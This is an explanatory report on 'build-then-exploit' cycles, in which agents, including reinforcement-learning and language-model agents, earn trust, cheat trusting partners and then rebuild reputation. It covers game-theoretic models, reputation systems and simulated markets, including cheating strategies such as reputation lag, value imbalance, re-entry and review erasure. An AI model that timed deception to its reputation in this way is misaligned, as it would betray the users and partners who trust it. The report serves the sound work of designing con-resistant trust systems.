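# Build-then-exploit cycles in reinforcement-learning and language-model agents under partner choice

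## What is a build-then-exploit cycle under partner choice?

In a build-then-exploit cycle, an agent behaves well until others trust it, cheats someone who does, and then behaves well again until the trust returns and it can cheat again. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. The pattern matters most under partner choice, where others can select, keep, refuse or leave the agent, and so have reason to look at its past behavior.

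Salehi-Abari and White illustrate the cycle with a miller and a baker in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. Bob, the miller, sells Carol, the baker, 50 kg of flour a day. After ten good shipments she doubles her order, and the next day Bob sends her poor flour at the usual price. Carol notices and goes back to 50 kg. Bob sends ten more good shipments, the order doubles, and he cheats again. Carol punishes him every time, but she makes the mistake of letting him earn back the larger order on the same terms, so he can repeat the cycle for as long as he likes.

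Bob acts deliberately, but it is less obvious whether software would come to behave the same way. This report covers reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, and agents that run on large language models. Researchers study both mostly in two small games.

### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) used the payoffs below, with the agent's own points first in each cell.

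| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. Taking turns defecting on each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since it averages only 2 points each per round. Exploitation in this game means defecting while the partner cooperates.

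In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised in 1995, two players move in turn. In the version used in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025), a sender and a receiver start with ten dollars each. The sender passes on any part of the ten, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender passes on everything, the receiver holds forty dollars. If the receiver then returns fifteen, the sender ends with fifteen and the receiver with twenty-five, so both are better off than at the start. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender loses all ten dollars. *Trust* here means the sender's voluntary exposure to that risk, and *trustworthiness* means the extent to which the receiver repays it, as in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026). Game theory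 predicts that a purely selfish receiver keeps everything and that a sender who foresees this sends nothing, but human senders typically send about half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, no matter how much the cooperator trusted it. But in the trust game, the receiver's temptation grows with the sum the sender hands over, as Bob's did when Carol doubled her order.

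### Partners, records and endings

Partner choice comes in several forms. Anastassacos and colleagues let every agent pick another at the start of each round, and the one picked could not refuse. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analyse fixed rules. The best known is Out-for-Tat, under which a pair stays together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the agent draws a new partner from the population. They compare it with always staying and always switching. Partner choice can also shape a whole network, as in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), where language-model agents with a reputation system gradually formed links among high-reputation cooperators and isolated the defectors.

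An agent's reputation stock is the standing it has accumulated in the record that others see. How hard the stock is to rebuild depends on the form of that record. Anastassacos and colleagues showed each agent only the others' most recent action, so one cooperative move fully restored a defector's reputation. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), buyers see running totals of good and bad ratings, so a seller can dilute a bad rating with good ones but can't remove it. Plain Out-for-Tat keeps no public record, so a defector loses its partner but meets the next one as a stranger and has no reputation to rebuild.

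How the game ends also matters. If the players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it, because nobody can punish the defection afterwards. If both players foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. With a random ending, the game stops after each round with some fixed probability. If that probability is one in ten, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected number of rounds still to come is the same however many have been played. Li and colleagues told their senders how many of ten rounds remained. In earlier experiments, they had also tried telling them that the game might end at any point with some probability. They point out that this random version is equivalent to a game without end, in which trusting and repaying trust can be an equilibrium.

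### Where an agent's policy comes from

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It can be as simple as a single number. In the analysis by Russell and colleagues, each agent has a fixed chance of cooperating, and learning moves that chance up or down.

A reinforcement-learning agent acquires its policy by playing many rounds and shifting towards whatever brought more reward. Anastassacos and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move it corrects the estimate:

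$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Only the $\gamma$ term lets a sacrifice now gain value from a good opportunity later, so with $\gamma$ at zero, an agent could never learn to build a reputation. What $s$ includes matters as much, because an agent that cannot observe its own standing, or the number of rounds left, cannot make its behavior depend on them.

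A developer trains a language-model agent before the game begins, first on a great deal of text and then on further examples and feedback. In the usual experiment, the model's weights stay fixed throughout the game, but its input text can change. This text includes a prompt with the rules, a role and a goal, plus some memory of earlier rounds. Li and colleagues wiped the conversation each round and supplied the average amount the receiver had returned so far. Lei and colleagues gave their sellers a persistent memory of profits, sales and ratings. The agent's policy therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the memory together, and changing one sentence in the prompt can produce a different policy.

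### Four patterns in ten rounds

Write C for cooperation and D for defection, and four kinds of conduct look like this:

| Pattern | Agent's moves | Partners' moves |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | DDDDDDDDDD | anything |
| Retaliation | CCCDCCCDCC | CCDCCCDCCC |
| One betrayal at the end | CCCCCCCCCD | CCCCCCCCCC |
| Build-then-exploit cycle | CCCDCCCDCC | CCCCCCCCCC |

The agent's column shows the same ten moves for retaliation and for the cycle. The retaliating agent plays tit-for-tat, starting with C and then copying its partner's last move, so each of its defections answers one by the partner. The cycling agent defects on partners who have done it no harm. Telling punishment from exploitation therefore requires looking at the partners' moves as well as the agent's.

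The backward argument about a known last round predicts the single betrayal at the end, at least for an agent that does not apply the argument to earlier rounds. Similarly, sellers who plan to leave a market no longer need a good reputation. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) lists this "exit" among the usual seller frauds, along with "re-entry", in which a cheat opens a new account. In both cases, the seller abandons or replaces the old reputation instead of rebuilding it. An agent that cooperates for a while and then defects for good (CCCCCCDDDD) is not a cycler either, since it exploits its reputation only once.

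Salehi-Abari and White write the true cycle as $(C^{\theta}D)^{+}$, meaning that the agent cooperates $\theta$ times, defects once, and repeats. In the table $\theta$ is 3. Their later paper, *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), replaces this fixed count with a threshold, so that the agent defects whenever its partner's trust in it reaches a chosen level and then cooperates until trust returns to that level. This is defection timed to reputation, which becomes more likely as the agent's reputation rises, with everything else held fixed, whereas defection timed to the end becomes more likely as the known number of remaining rounds falls. An agent can do both, and a defection in the last round by an agent with an excellent record fits either description.

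### Why a cure for constant cheating may invite the cycle

Most reputation systems handle constant defection easily, because the defector's record turns bad and partners go elsewhere until there is no one left to exploit. Build-then-exploit cycles are harder to handle, and the usual advice to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose does not fully solve the problem.

Salehi-Abari and White demonstrated this on a trust model by Yu and Singh, in which trust runs from −1 to +1. They set it so that, once trust is positive, each cooperation closes 5% of the remaining gap to full trust, while a defection from a high level doubles the gap. That looks severe. A constant defector sinks towards −1. A cycler, though, needs only enough cooperations to halve the gap again, and since $0.95^{14}$ is about 0.49, fourteen will do. In general, if each cooperation closes a share $g$ of the gap and a defection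 divides the gap by $1-l$, the number needed is

$$\theta = \frac{\ln(1-l)}{\ln(1-g)}$$

The number of earlier betrayals does not appear in the formula, so the hundredth is no harder to repair than the first. In simulations of 400 interactions, agents that cooperated twenty or more times between defections ended up rated trustworthy. Models that estimate the share of good transactions are more lenient still, since a cheat needs four cooperations after each defection to get back to a trust value of 0.8.

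Salehi-Abari and White propose a longer memory as the remedy. In their scheme, every defection makes trust grow more slowly afterwards and fall further at the next defection, so each repair takes more cooperations than the last. They prove that an agent repeating a cycle of fixed length cannot exploit the scheme forever. In the flour story, a second baker, Alice, applies this principle to Bob. She asks for more good shipments after each fraud, and cancels the contract after five rounds of this.

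Less scrutiny of trusted sellers would make the problem worse. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) design penalties for language-model merchants. They assume that misled customers complain less often about a seller with a high rating. In their default setting, a complaint is about 4.6 times as likely at the bottom of the reputation scale as at the top. A flat penalty per complaint then deters the best-rated sellers least, and a seller's expected penalty for cheating is lowest just after it has built its reputation. They therefore make the penalty rise with reputation. The drop in complaints is a plausible modelling assumption, but they did not estimate it from market data.

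Tests of reputation systems can easily miss build-then-exploit cycles. Kerr and Cohen (2009) observed in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that designers often test these systems on simple agents that cheat at random. Success against those agents gives little assurance that a system will withstand one that chooses when to cheat.

### Learned, reasoned, or only a phase of training

If a program's moves show cooperation, exploitation and recovery, the pattern could have arisen in at least three ways, only two of which involve an agent that cycles.

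A reinforcement learner may have found the cycle through reward, without being told about it. Defecting at a high standing and then repairing the damage earned more over many trials, so the trained policy repeats this whenever the same observations recur. A language model can arrive at the cycle without practice, by reading the rules and working out that early good conduct will benefit it later. This reasoning can vary a good deal between models. In transcripts from Li and colleagues, two models were given the same ten-round trust game and told to maximise profit. DeepSeek-R1 considered testing its partner with small sums in the first rounds, while o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, reasoned as though the game had a single round and sent nothing. Both were senders and had no chance to exploit anybody, but a reasoned cycle would require the kind of planning DeepSeek-R1 showed. A plan in a transcript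 is weaker evidence of a cycle than the moves themselves.

The remaining possibility is a training oscillation, in which cooperation rises and falls across a population as it learns. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues first learned to defect, then to seek out cooperators and exploit them, and later mostly to cooperate. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cooperation dropped steeply over the first 3,000 training steps and then recovered, unless defectors had taken over completely. These are single falls and recoveries, and even a long series of them would not be a build-then-exploit cycle, because the cooperation rate is an average over many agents whose policies are changing. At any moment, each agent may be following a policy as simple as "always defect".

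We can tell the difference by stopping the learning and watching one finished policy play, though a pattern that looks like a cycle can still arise by chance. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability of 0.8 will defect about twice in ten rounds, and CCCDCCCDCC is as likely as any other ten-round sequence with two defections. Distinguishing that agent from Bob requires many more rounds and a statistical test.

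## When does it pay to build a reputation and then exploit it?

Bob's scheme pays only if one bad shipment brings in more than he loses while Carol's order is small. A simple model makes that comparison exact and shows which features of a reputation system matter and by how much. The model is an illustration and does not describe any real market.

### A worked model

An agent has a reputation stock $s$, a whole number from 0 to a cap $S$. In each round, $s+1$ partners choose it. If the agent treats them honestly, it earns $r$ from each and its stock rises by one, up to the cap. If it exploits them, it earns a larger amount $t$ from each and its stock falls by $d$, but never below zero. The partners apply this rule mechanically and, like Carol, ignore how often the agent has cheated and recovered before.

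At the cap, steady honesty earns $r(S+1)$ per round. Exploiting once brings in an extra $(t-r)(S+1)$, after which the agent needs $d$ honest rounds to climb back. In the first of those rounds it has $d$ fewer partners than it would have had at the cap, in the next $d-1$ fewer, and so on down to one. That makes $d(d+1)/2$ lost partners in all, each worth $r$. Exploiting at the cap and rebuilding therefore beats steady honesty, in average payoff, when

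$$(t-r)(S+1) > r\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{t}{r} > 1+\frac{d(d+1)}{2(S+1)}.$$

When the agent returns to the cap, it faces the same choice, so if exploitation is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile every time. The thresholds below are for $S=4$.

| Fall in stock after exploitation, $d$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle pays if $t/r$ exceeds | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3 |

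The threshold rises faster than $d$ because an agent whose reputation falls further takes longer to repair it and also loses more partners in each round of repair. A higher cap lowers the threshold for a given $d$, because a popular agent can cheat more partners at once.

The two games from the previous section give an idea of realistic values. Defecting on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma earns 4 points instead of 3, a ratio of about 1.33, so under these rules a cycle would be worthwhile only if each defection lowered reputation by one step. In the trust-game example, the receiver gains $15 if it repays and $30 if it keeps everything, a ratio of 2. A cycle would then be worthwhile if each defection lowered reputation by one or two steps, but not by three.

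### The same penalty with two temptations

Now let $r=1$, $S=4$ and $d=4$, so that one act of exploitation wipes out a full reputation. Steady honesty at the cap earns 5 per round. One cycle of exploiting and rebuilding takes five rounds:

| Round | Stock | Partners | Move | Payoff if $t=2$ | Payoff if $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | exploit | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | honest | 1 | 1 |
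| 3 | 1 | 2 | honest | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | honest | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | honest | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | | | 4 | 6 |

Honesty earns 5 per round. The cycle averages 4 when $t=2$ and 6 when $t=4$, so it beats honesty only in the second case. An agent that exploits in every round never has more than one partner after the first round and earns only $t$ per round, which is 4 in the second case. For any $t$ between 3 and 5, the cycle earns more than honesty, and honesty earns more than constant cheating, so a test that compares honesty only with constant cheating would not show that the cycle pays best.

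A known last round changes when the agent exploits. With $t=2$ again, the agent exploits in the last round because it has no future partners to lose. With two rounds left and a full stock, exploiting at once would earn 10 and then 2, while waiting earns 5 and then 10. Waiting also earns more at every lower stock and in every earlier round, so the agent stays honest until the last round and exploits only then. These partners look only at the stock, not at how many rounds remain, so cooperation does not unravel back to the first round the way it does between two players who both reason about the end.

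When $t=4$, the best choice depends on both reputation and the number of rounds left. An agent at the reputation cap with five rounds left does better to exploit immediately (42 points against 40), since it has time to rebuild most of its reputation and exploit again at the end. With two or three rounds left, it does better to wait and exploit only in the last round, because it could not rebuild in time. So, at the same reputation, exploitation does not simply become more frequent as the rounds run out.

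A random ending makes exploitation more attractive, because the gain is immediate and the losses come later, if the game lasts that long. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, the threshold for $d=4$ falls from 3 to about 2.6. With $t=2$, an agent at the cap does better by exploiting if the chance of the game ending exceeds about 32% per round.

### Slower recovery, or none

A penalty in this model can remove at most the whole stock, so $d$ alone can raise the threshold only to $1+S/2$. To deter a stronger temptation, the system must also slow recovery. If each step up takes $m$ honest rounds instead of one, the agent loses $m$ times as many partners while recovering. With $S=d=4$, setting $m=2$ raises the threshold from 3 to 5. In the scheme of Salehi-Abari and White (2010), every repair takes longer than the last, which is like having $m$ grow with each betrayal, so the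 cycle eventually stops being worthwhile whatever the ratio $t/r$.

In the model, a disgraced agent also has one partner to start again with. If $s$ partners chose it instead of $s+1$, an agent with no reputation would have nobody to treat honestly and could never recover. Exploitation with $d=4$ would then end its income for good, so no temptation, however large, would make it worthwhile in the long run. *The Reputation Trap* (2021) examines this danger in a game where newcomers decide whether to deal with a long-lived player. Newcomers get nothing if they stay out, lose 1 if they enter and the player makes no effort, and gain if they enter and it makes an effort. If they all stay out, the player cannot show that it has reformed. A market that shuts out cheats completely prevents cycles, but it also traps sellers whose bad record came from bad luck.

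### Buyers who expect to be cheated

Carol never asks why her miller has been so reliable lately. Economists usually assume that buyers do ask, and look for an equilibrium, in which the seller and the buyers each respond in the best way to the other's behavior. In the standard setting, one long-lived seller meets a series of buyers who each buy once. The cycle can survive there, even though a high reputation would seem to be worth nothing if everyone knows that sellers cheat as soon as they have one.

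*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows that a build-then-exploit cycle can survive if records are short. Each new buyer sees only what the seller did in the last few periods. The seller may be honest by nature or an opportunist. While a betrayal is still on the record, buyers know the seller is an opportunist, but they trust it a little more each period because it has a reason to behave while it works its way back to a clean record. Once the betrayal drops off the record, the next buyer can't tell this seller from an honest one and is exposed to another betrayal. The informed buyers profit from the rising reputation, which they help to inflate, at the expense of uninformed buyers who come later. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble.

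Liu and Skrzypacz's market resembles the worked model with $d=S$. If the record covers four periods, the number of honest periods since the last betrayal rises from 0 to 4 and drops back to 0 when the seller cheats. Liu and Skrzypacz derive the growth of trust from the buyers' own interests, whereas the growing number of partners in the worked model was an assumption.

### Why hiding the order of events can stop the cycle

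The result reverses when buyers see only how many good and bad actions the seller took in the last $K$ periods, without their order. Many online marketplaces display ratings this way. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, proves that it is then never optimal for a seller to cheat from a clean record and later restore it. By his account, these cycles occur in every equilibrium of Liu and Skrzypacz's model.

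Counting actions is only half of the explanation, because Pei also makes a different assumption about the seller's costs. In his example, a seller offers customised goods, such as printed shirts, and the buyer can keep the whole order or return part of it. Customising costs the seller an extra $c$ if the buyer keeps everything, but $c+v$ if the buyer returns some, because the seller must then resell goods made to somebody else's design. Honest work therefore costs less when the buyer trusts the seller. Liu and Skrzypacz assume the opposite, that a trusted seller has more to gain by cheating, and so do the worked model and the trust game. The prisoner's dilemma of the previous section is the borderline case, because defecting gains one point whatever the other player does.

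A comparison of two sellers shows how the two assumptions work together. One has a clean record, and the other's only bad action is about to drop out of view. Either seller will have a clean record after acting honestly now, or a record with one new betrayal after cheating, so the same action gives both the same future. If a seller is honest just before its record becomes clean and cheats just after, the reason must be the immediate payoff, which depends on how much the current buyer trusts it.

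In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, buyers trust a seller with a clean record more, and more trust makes cheating more profitable, so the seller waits until its record is clean and then cheats. In Pei's model, more trust makes cheating less attractive, so a seller with reason to be honest when its record is almost clean has even more reason to be honest when it is clean, unless buyers trust the almost-clean record at least as much.

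The counts rule out that last possibility, because buyers who see one bad action in the last $K$ can't tell an old betrayal from a fresh one and so must trust both records equally. If they trust them as much as a clean record, the seller gains nothing by cleaning up its record. Pei shows that the seller would then do better in at least one of two ways: by cheating a period earlier, just before the record becomes clean, or by cheating at that point and working back to it each time, so that the record always contains one bad action.

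The seller therefore cheats from a clean record at most once in an endless game. A buyer who sees a clean record can be almost sure the seller will be honest, and a patient seller can earn nearly as much as it would by always being honest, even if buyers remember only one period.

Pei's result still leaves room for regular cheating. Suppose a buyer will keep the whole order only if she puts the chance of honest work at 75% or more. If records cover four periods, there is an equilibrium in which the seller cheats in every fourth period. Each buyer then sees one bad action in the last four. She doesn't know how long the game has lasted, so she puts her chance of being cheated at about one in four, and accepts. If records covered only three periods, one bad action would suggest a one-in-three chance, and she would refuse. Longer records therefore let more buyers see each betrayal but make them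 less worried by it. Pei proves that when records are shorter than the cutoff, which is four periods in this example, patient sellers are honest in almost every period of every equilibrium.

The seller that cheats every fourth period plays CCCDCCCD, the same moves as the cycler in the previous section. But once the pattern is under way, its visible reputation never changes, because each defection comes just as the previous one is about to drop out of buyers' view, which keeps the count at one in four. The defections are therefore not timed to its visible reputation, although anyone who looked only at the sequence of moves would take them for a build-then-exploit cycle.

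### Complete records

*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2018) shows that the cycle can continue even when a seller's record is complete and permanent. In this model, every seller is tempted to cheat, and sellers differ only in how much honest work costs them. A seller earns 1 by cheating a buyer who trusts it and $1-\theta$ by serving that buyer well, where $\theta$ is a cost that only the seller knows. The seller's reputation is the probability that buyers assign to it having the lowest possible cost.

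Reputations can recover because no type of seller is perfectly honest. Every type cheats occasionally, so a betrayal is only weak evidence that a seller has a high cost, and good service afterwards can outweigh it. If one type never cheated, a single betrayal would prove that a seller was not of that type, and no amount of later good conduct could change that.

In the equilibria with the highest payoff for the seller, the seller's reputation rises each time it serves honestly and falls each time it cheats. Sellers with higher costs randomize between honest and dishonest service until their reputation is nearly perfect, then always cheat for one period, after which they can rebuild it. Buyers keep buying because honest service stays likely enough in each period to make the purchase worthwhile.

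Suppose a buyer gains 1 from good service and loses 1 from bad, so she buys whenever she expects good service at least half the time. Suppose also that good service costs the seller 0.4. If buyers knew this cost, the seller could average at most 0.6. If the seller could commit to good service exactly half the time, it would average 0.8. In Pei's model, the seller's best payoff approaches 0.8 as the lowest possible cost in the market approaches zero, but the seller must be patient to get close to that payoff. It does best when each act shifts buyers' beliefs only slightly, because it can then cheat more often over the long run without ruining its reputation.

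Liu and Skrzypacz's result is stronger than Pei's. Their cycles appear in every equilibrium of their model, while Pei's gradual building and exploitation of a reputation occurs in the equilibria that are best for the seller, and the model also has other equilibria. Pei's result therefore shows that the cycle can occur even when sellers have full records, but not that it will.

### Sellers who can erase the record

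A seller that can delete a bad review does not need to rebuild its reputation. This corresponds to $d=0$ in the worked model, where exploitation is profitable whenever $t$ exceeds $r$ by more than the cost of deletion. Such a seller would cheat in every round against partners who follow a fixed rule.

Buyers who know about the deletions respond differently. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) assumes that some sellers are honest and never erase their actions, while opportunistic sellers can erase an action for less than it costs to supply high quality. Buyers see the remaining actions but not how many are missing. Pei's examples are sellers who bribe customers or threaten to sue them to get complaints removed, and he cites a finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive although many buyers are dissatisfied.

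In this market a long good record is valuable, and opportunists supply high quality for a time to build one. But if sellers stay in the market long enough, an opportunist's overall payoff is close to what it would get if nobody ever trusted it. A seller can cheat, erase the evidence and keep the record it had, so it will work to build a longer one only if its prospects improve quickly with each good action. But buyers expect honest sellers to have long records, so they distrust short ones, and the longer sellers typically last, the longer a record must be to convince buyers. When sellers last long enough, reputation grows too slowly to justify the effort. Even a small share of opportunists is enough to cause this, because the possibility of erasure makes every short record suspect.

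All of these models describe sellers and buyers who already know their best responses to each other. The models don't cover how a program would find those responses, and a reinforcement learner that starts with random moves may never do so.

### Cheats in simulated markets

Real reputation systems are cruder than the buyers in these theories, and Kerr and Cohen showed how much sellers can gain by exploiting them with simple cheating strategies. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a planned method of cheating. An honest sale earned a profit of 25% of the price, while a cheating seller delivered nothing and kept the whole price. Cheating a customer therefore paid four times as much as serving one, the same ratio as in the tempting case of the worked model.

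They tested five systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learned only from their own purchases. The Beta Reputation System, TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's system also used other buyers' reports. In Basic Trunits, sellers deposited units of trust on every sale and forfeited them if they cheated. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's profit, so a figure above 100% means cheating paid better.

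| System | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 146% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 126% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% | 292% |

Reputation lag is the delay between a fraud and its discovery. In the simulation, buyers learned the outcome of a purchase after 14 days, so a seller that had been honest for 45 days could cheat for the next 15 before its rating suffered much. It then abandoned the account and opened another. Sellers using re-entry skipped the honest phase and moved from one new account to the next. Re-entry worked against every system because all gave unknown sellers a chance to trade.

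Value imbalance comes closest to a build-then-exploit cycle. The seller is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones, keeping a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales to maintain a respectable rating. The worked model assumes the same stakes in every round, so it understates what this seller can gain by rebuilding its reputation on the sales where honesty costs least. Value imbalance beat honesty in every system except Basic Trunits, where the units gained or lost depend on the value of the sale. Basic Trunits has a different weakness, which Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. A seller with steady business earns more units than it needs and can use the surplus to cheat without losing any sales.

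Kerr and Cohen chose the cheats' timings arbitrarily, so a better-informed cheat might do even better. On the other hand, they report one run for each combination, though they say that results varied little between runs. Two-thirds of their sellers were also dishonest to some degree. Because the cheats followed scripts, the simulations show that the reputation systems could be exploited in these ways, but not that a learning agent or a language-model seller would discover how.

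### What eBay sellers did before they left

The best-known evidence on people comes from *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010), which tracks the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less.

That sequence is nearly the opposite of a cycle. To exploit its customers again, a seller would have to improve its service after the first bad rating and win back its standing. In the working paper where Cabral and Hortaçsu first set out their theory, a seller instead puts in less effort after its first negative rating, because it has less reputation left to protect, and more bad ratings follow. The same paper suggests that sellers with poor records may leave and return under a new identity, and that some sellers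 build up good feedback as buyers before they begin to sell. Building feedback this way resembles value imbalance, because the seller earns trust in one kind of transaction and can exploit it in another.

The 2010 paper found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average, but its abstract doesn't give the size of the increase. Lei and colleagues attribute a figure of 44% to the paper, so that figure rests on their citation.

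Even the direction of causation is unclear. A seller that has decided to leave may stop caring about its customers, which would be defection timed to its exit. But Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, so a run of bad ratings may have driven some of them out of business. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show whether a seller had already decided to leave when its service got worse.

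## What have reinforcement-learning agents learned when they can choose partners?

A reinforcement learner can find the build-then-exploit cycle only by trial and error. In the main experiments with partner choice, the learners mostly ended up cooperating, often after a period of exploiting cooperators. None of these experiments shows a trained agent that builds a reputation, exploits it and builds it again. This is weaker evidence against the cycle than it may seem, because most of the agents could not observe their own reputation and so could not time their behavior to it.

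### Choosing cooperators in order to cheat them

Later work builds on the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which agents chose a partner at the start of every round and then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had two small neural networks. The selection network received the latest action of every other agent and chose a partner. The playing network received only the current partner's latest action and chose whether to cooperate. Choosing a partner earned no points, so the selection network had to learn from the points earned in the game that followed. The agents valued a reward ten rounds away at about 90% of an immediate one. To explore, they chose a random partner one time in ten and a random move one time in twenty.

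When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, the populations went through four phases, which appear in the average over 14 runs.

| Training episodes (approximate) | What most agents did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | Defected, and had not yet learned whom to pick |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Picked partners who had just cooperated, and defected on them |
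| 5,000 to 15,000 | Increasingly retaliated against defectors and cooperated with cooperators |
| After 15,000 | Cooperated, mostly by playing tit-for-tat |

In the second phase the agents became better at finding cooperators, which made defection more rewarding. But this also gave cooperators more games and so more chances to score. The random moves also produced enough cooperation for some agents to learn that cooperating could be rewarding, and that defection was the best response to a partner who had just defected. As tit-for-tat spread, exploiters found fewer victims. They couldn't tell an agent that always cooperated from a tit-for-tat player that had just cooperated, and the tit-for-tat player would see their last defection and defect in return. By 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation had overtaken exploitation as the most common outcome, and about 90% of the agents chosen as partners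 had cooperated in their last game.

This result depended on how much the agents explored. With more random play, the populations passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. They never reached cooperation when they explored too little, even in twice as many episodes.

### Exploitation without building

In the second phase, some agents exploited others without first earning their trust. They didn't need trust because the agents they picked could not refuse to play, so a defector with a bad record could pick a cooperator every round. A good record did attract partners, but at that stage most of them came to defect. Around episode 2,500, agents chose cooperators far more often than they chose other agents, yet the cooperators earned about as much as everyone else.

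The design also ruled out most forms of building. The playing network's input had two possible values, "my partner last cooperated" and "my partner last defected", and it could respond to each by cooperating or defecting. That allows only four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. None of them depends on the agent's own record or the round number. Bob the miller could not have run his scheme with any of these strategies, because he had to know how many good shipments he had made since the last bad one.

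Reverse tit-for-tat partly resembles the build-then-exploit cycle when it plays repeatedly with a tit-for-tat partner. Starting from mutual good standing, its moves repeat the pattern DDCC. It exploits the partner, defects again as the partner retaliates, then cooperates for two rounds, with the partner cooperating again in the second. It has no access to its own record, but the partner's retaliation carries the same information. The four moves earn 4, 1, 0 and 3 points, an average of 2, against 3 for steady cooperation. Given this lower return, it is unsurprising that the agents abandoned reverse tit-for-tat early in training.

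A one-action record also penalizes agents for punishing defectors. A tit-for-tat player that defected on a defector looked like a defector in the next round, so others were less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and benefited from the tit-for-tat players keeping defectors in check. These cooperators earned the most in the third phase.

### Why cooperation needs a mixed population

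These results come from simulations, which show that partner choice can produce cooperation but not exactly when it will. Russell and colleagues worked out the conditions mathematically for learners under fixed partner rules such as Out-for-Tat. Their agents learn by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more or less probable according to the reward that follows it. An agent gains $b$ if its partner cooperates and a further $c$ if the agent itself defects, whatever the partner does. The game of Anastassacos and colleagues has this form, with $b=3$ and $c=1$.

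Each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating. Consider an agent that plays two rounds under Out-for-Tat. If it defects in the first round, it always draws a new partner, who cooperates with the population's average probability $\mu$. If it cooperates, it keeps a partner who cooperated and replaces one who defected. A partner of type $y$ cooperates with probability $y$, so the chance that the agent meets cooperation in the second round is the population average of

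$$y\cdot y+(1-y)\,\mu,$$

which equals $\mu+\mathrm{Var}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the expected reward in the second by $b\cdot\mathrm{Var}$. The agent gives up $c$ whenever it cooperates, and it uses the same probability in both rounds, so the total advantage of cooperation is

$$b\cdot\mathrm{Var}-2c.$$

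Learning pushes an agent towards cooperation when this is positive and towards defection when it is negative.

Suppose $b=10$ and $c=1$, and half the population always cooperates while the other half always defects, so the variance is 0.25. An agent that cooperates in the first round meets a cooperator half the time and keeps that partner. Otherwise it draws a new partner, who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It therefore has a 75% chance of having a cooperative partner in the second round, compared with 50% if it had defected. The extra 25% is worth 2.5 points, and cooperating in both rounds gives up 2 points, for a net gain of 0.5.

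Partner choice helps cooperators only when agents differ from one another. If every agent instead cooperates half the time, the average level of cooperation is the same, but the variance between agents is zero and the balance is −2. A partner that has just cooperated is then no more likely than a stranger to cooperate next time, so there is no reason to give anything up to keep it.

The +0.5 is the incentive for an agent that enters this population with an intermediate probability of cooperating. The size of each learning step also depends on a factor $x^2(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the agent's probability of cooperating. The factor is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1, so agents that always defect or always cooperate do not change.

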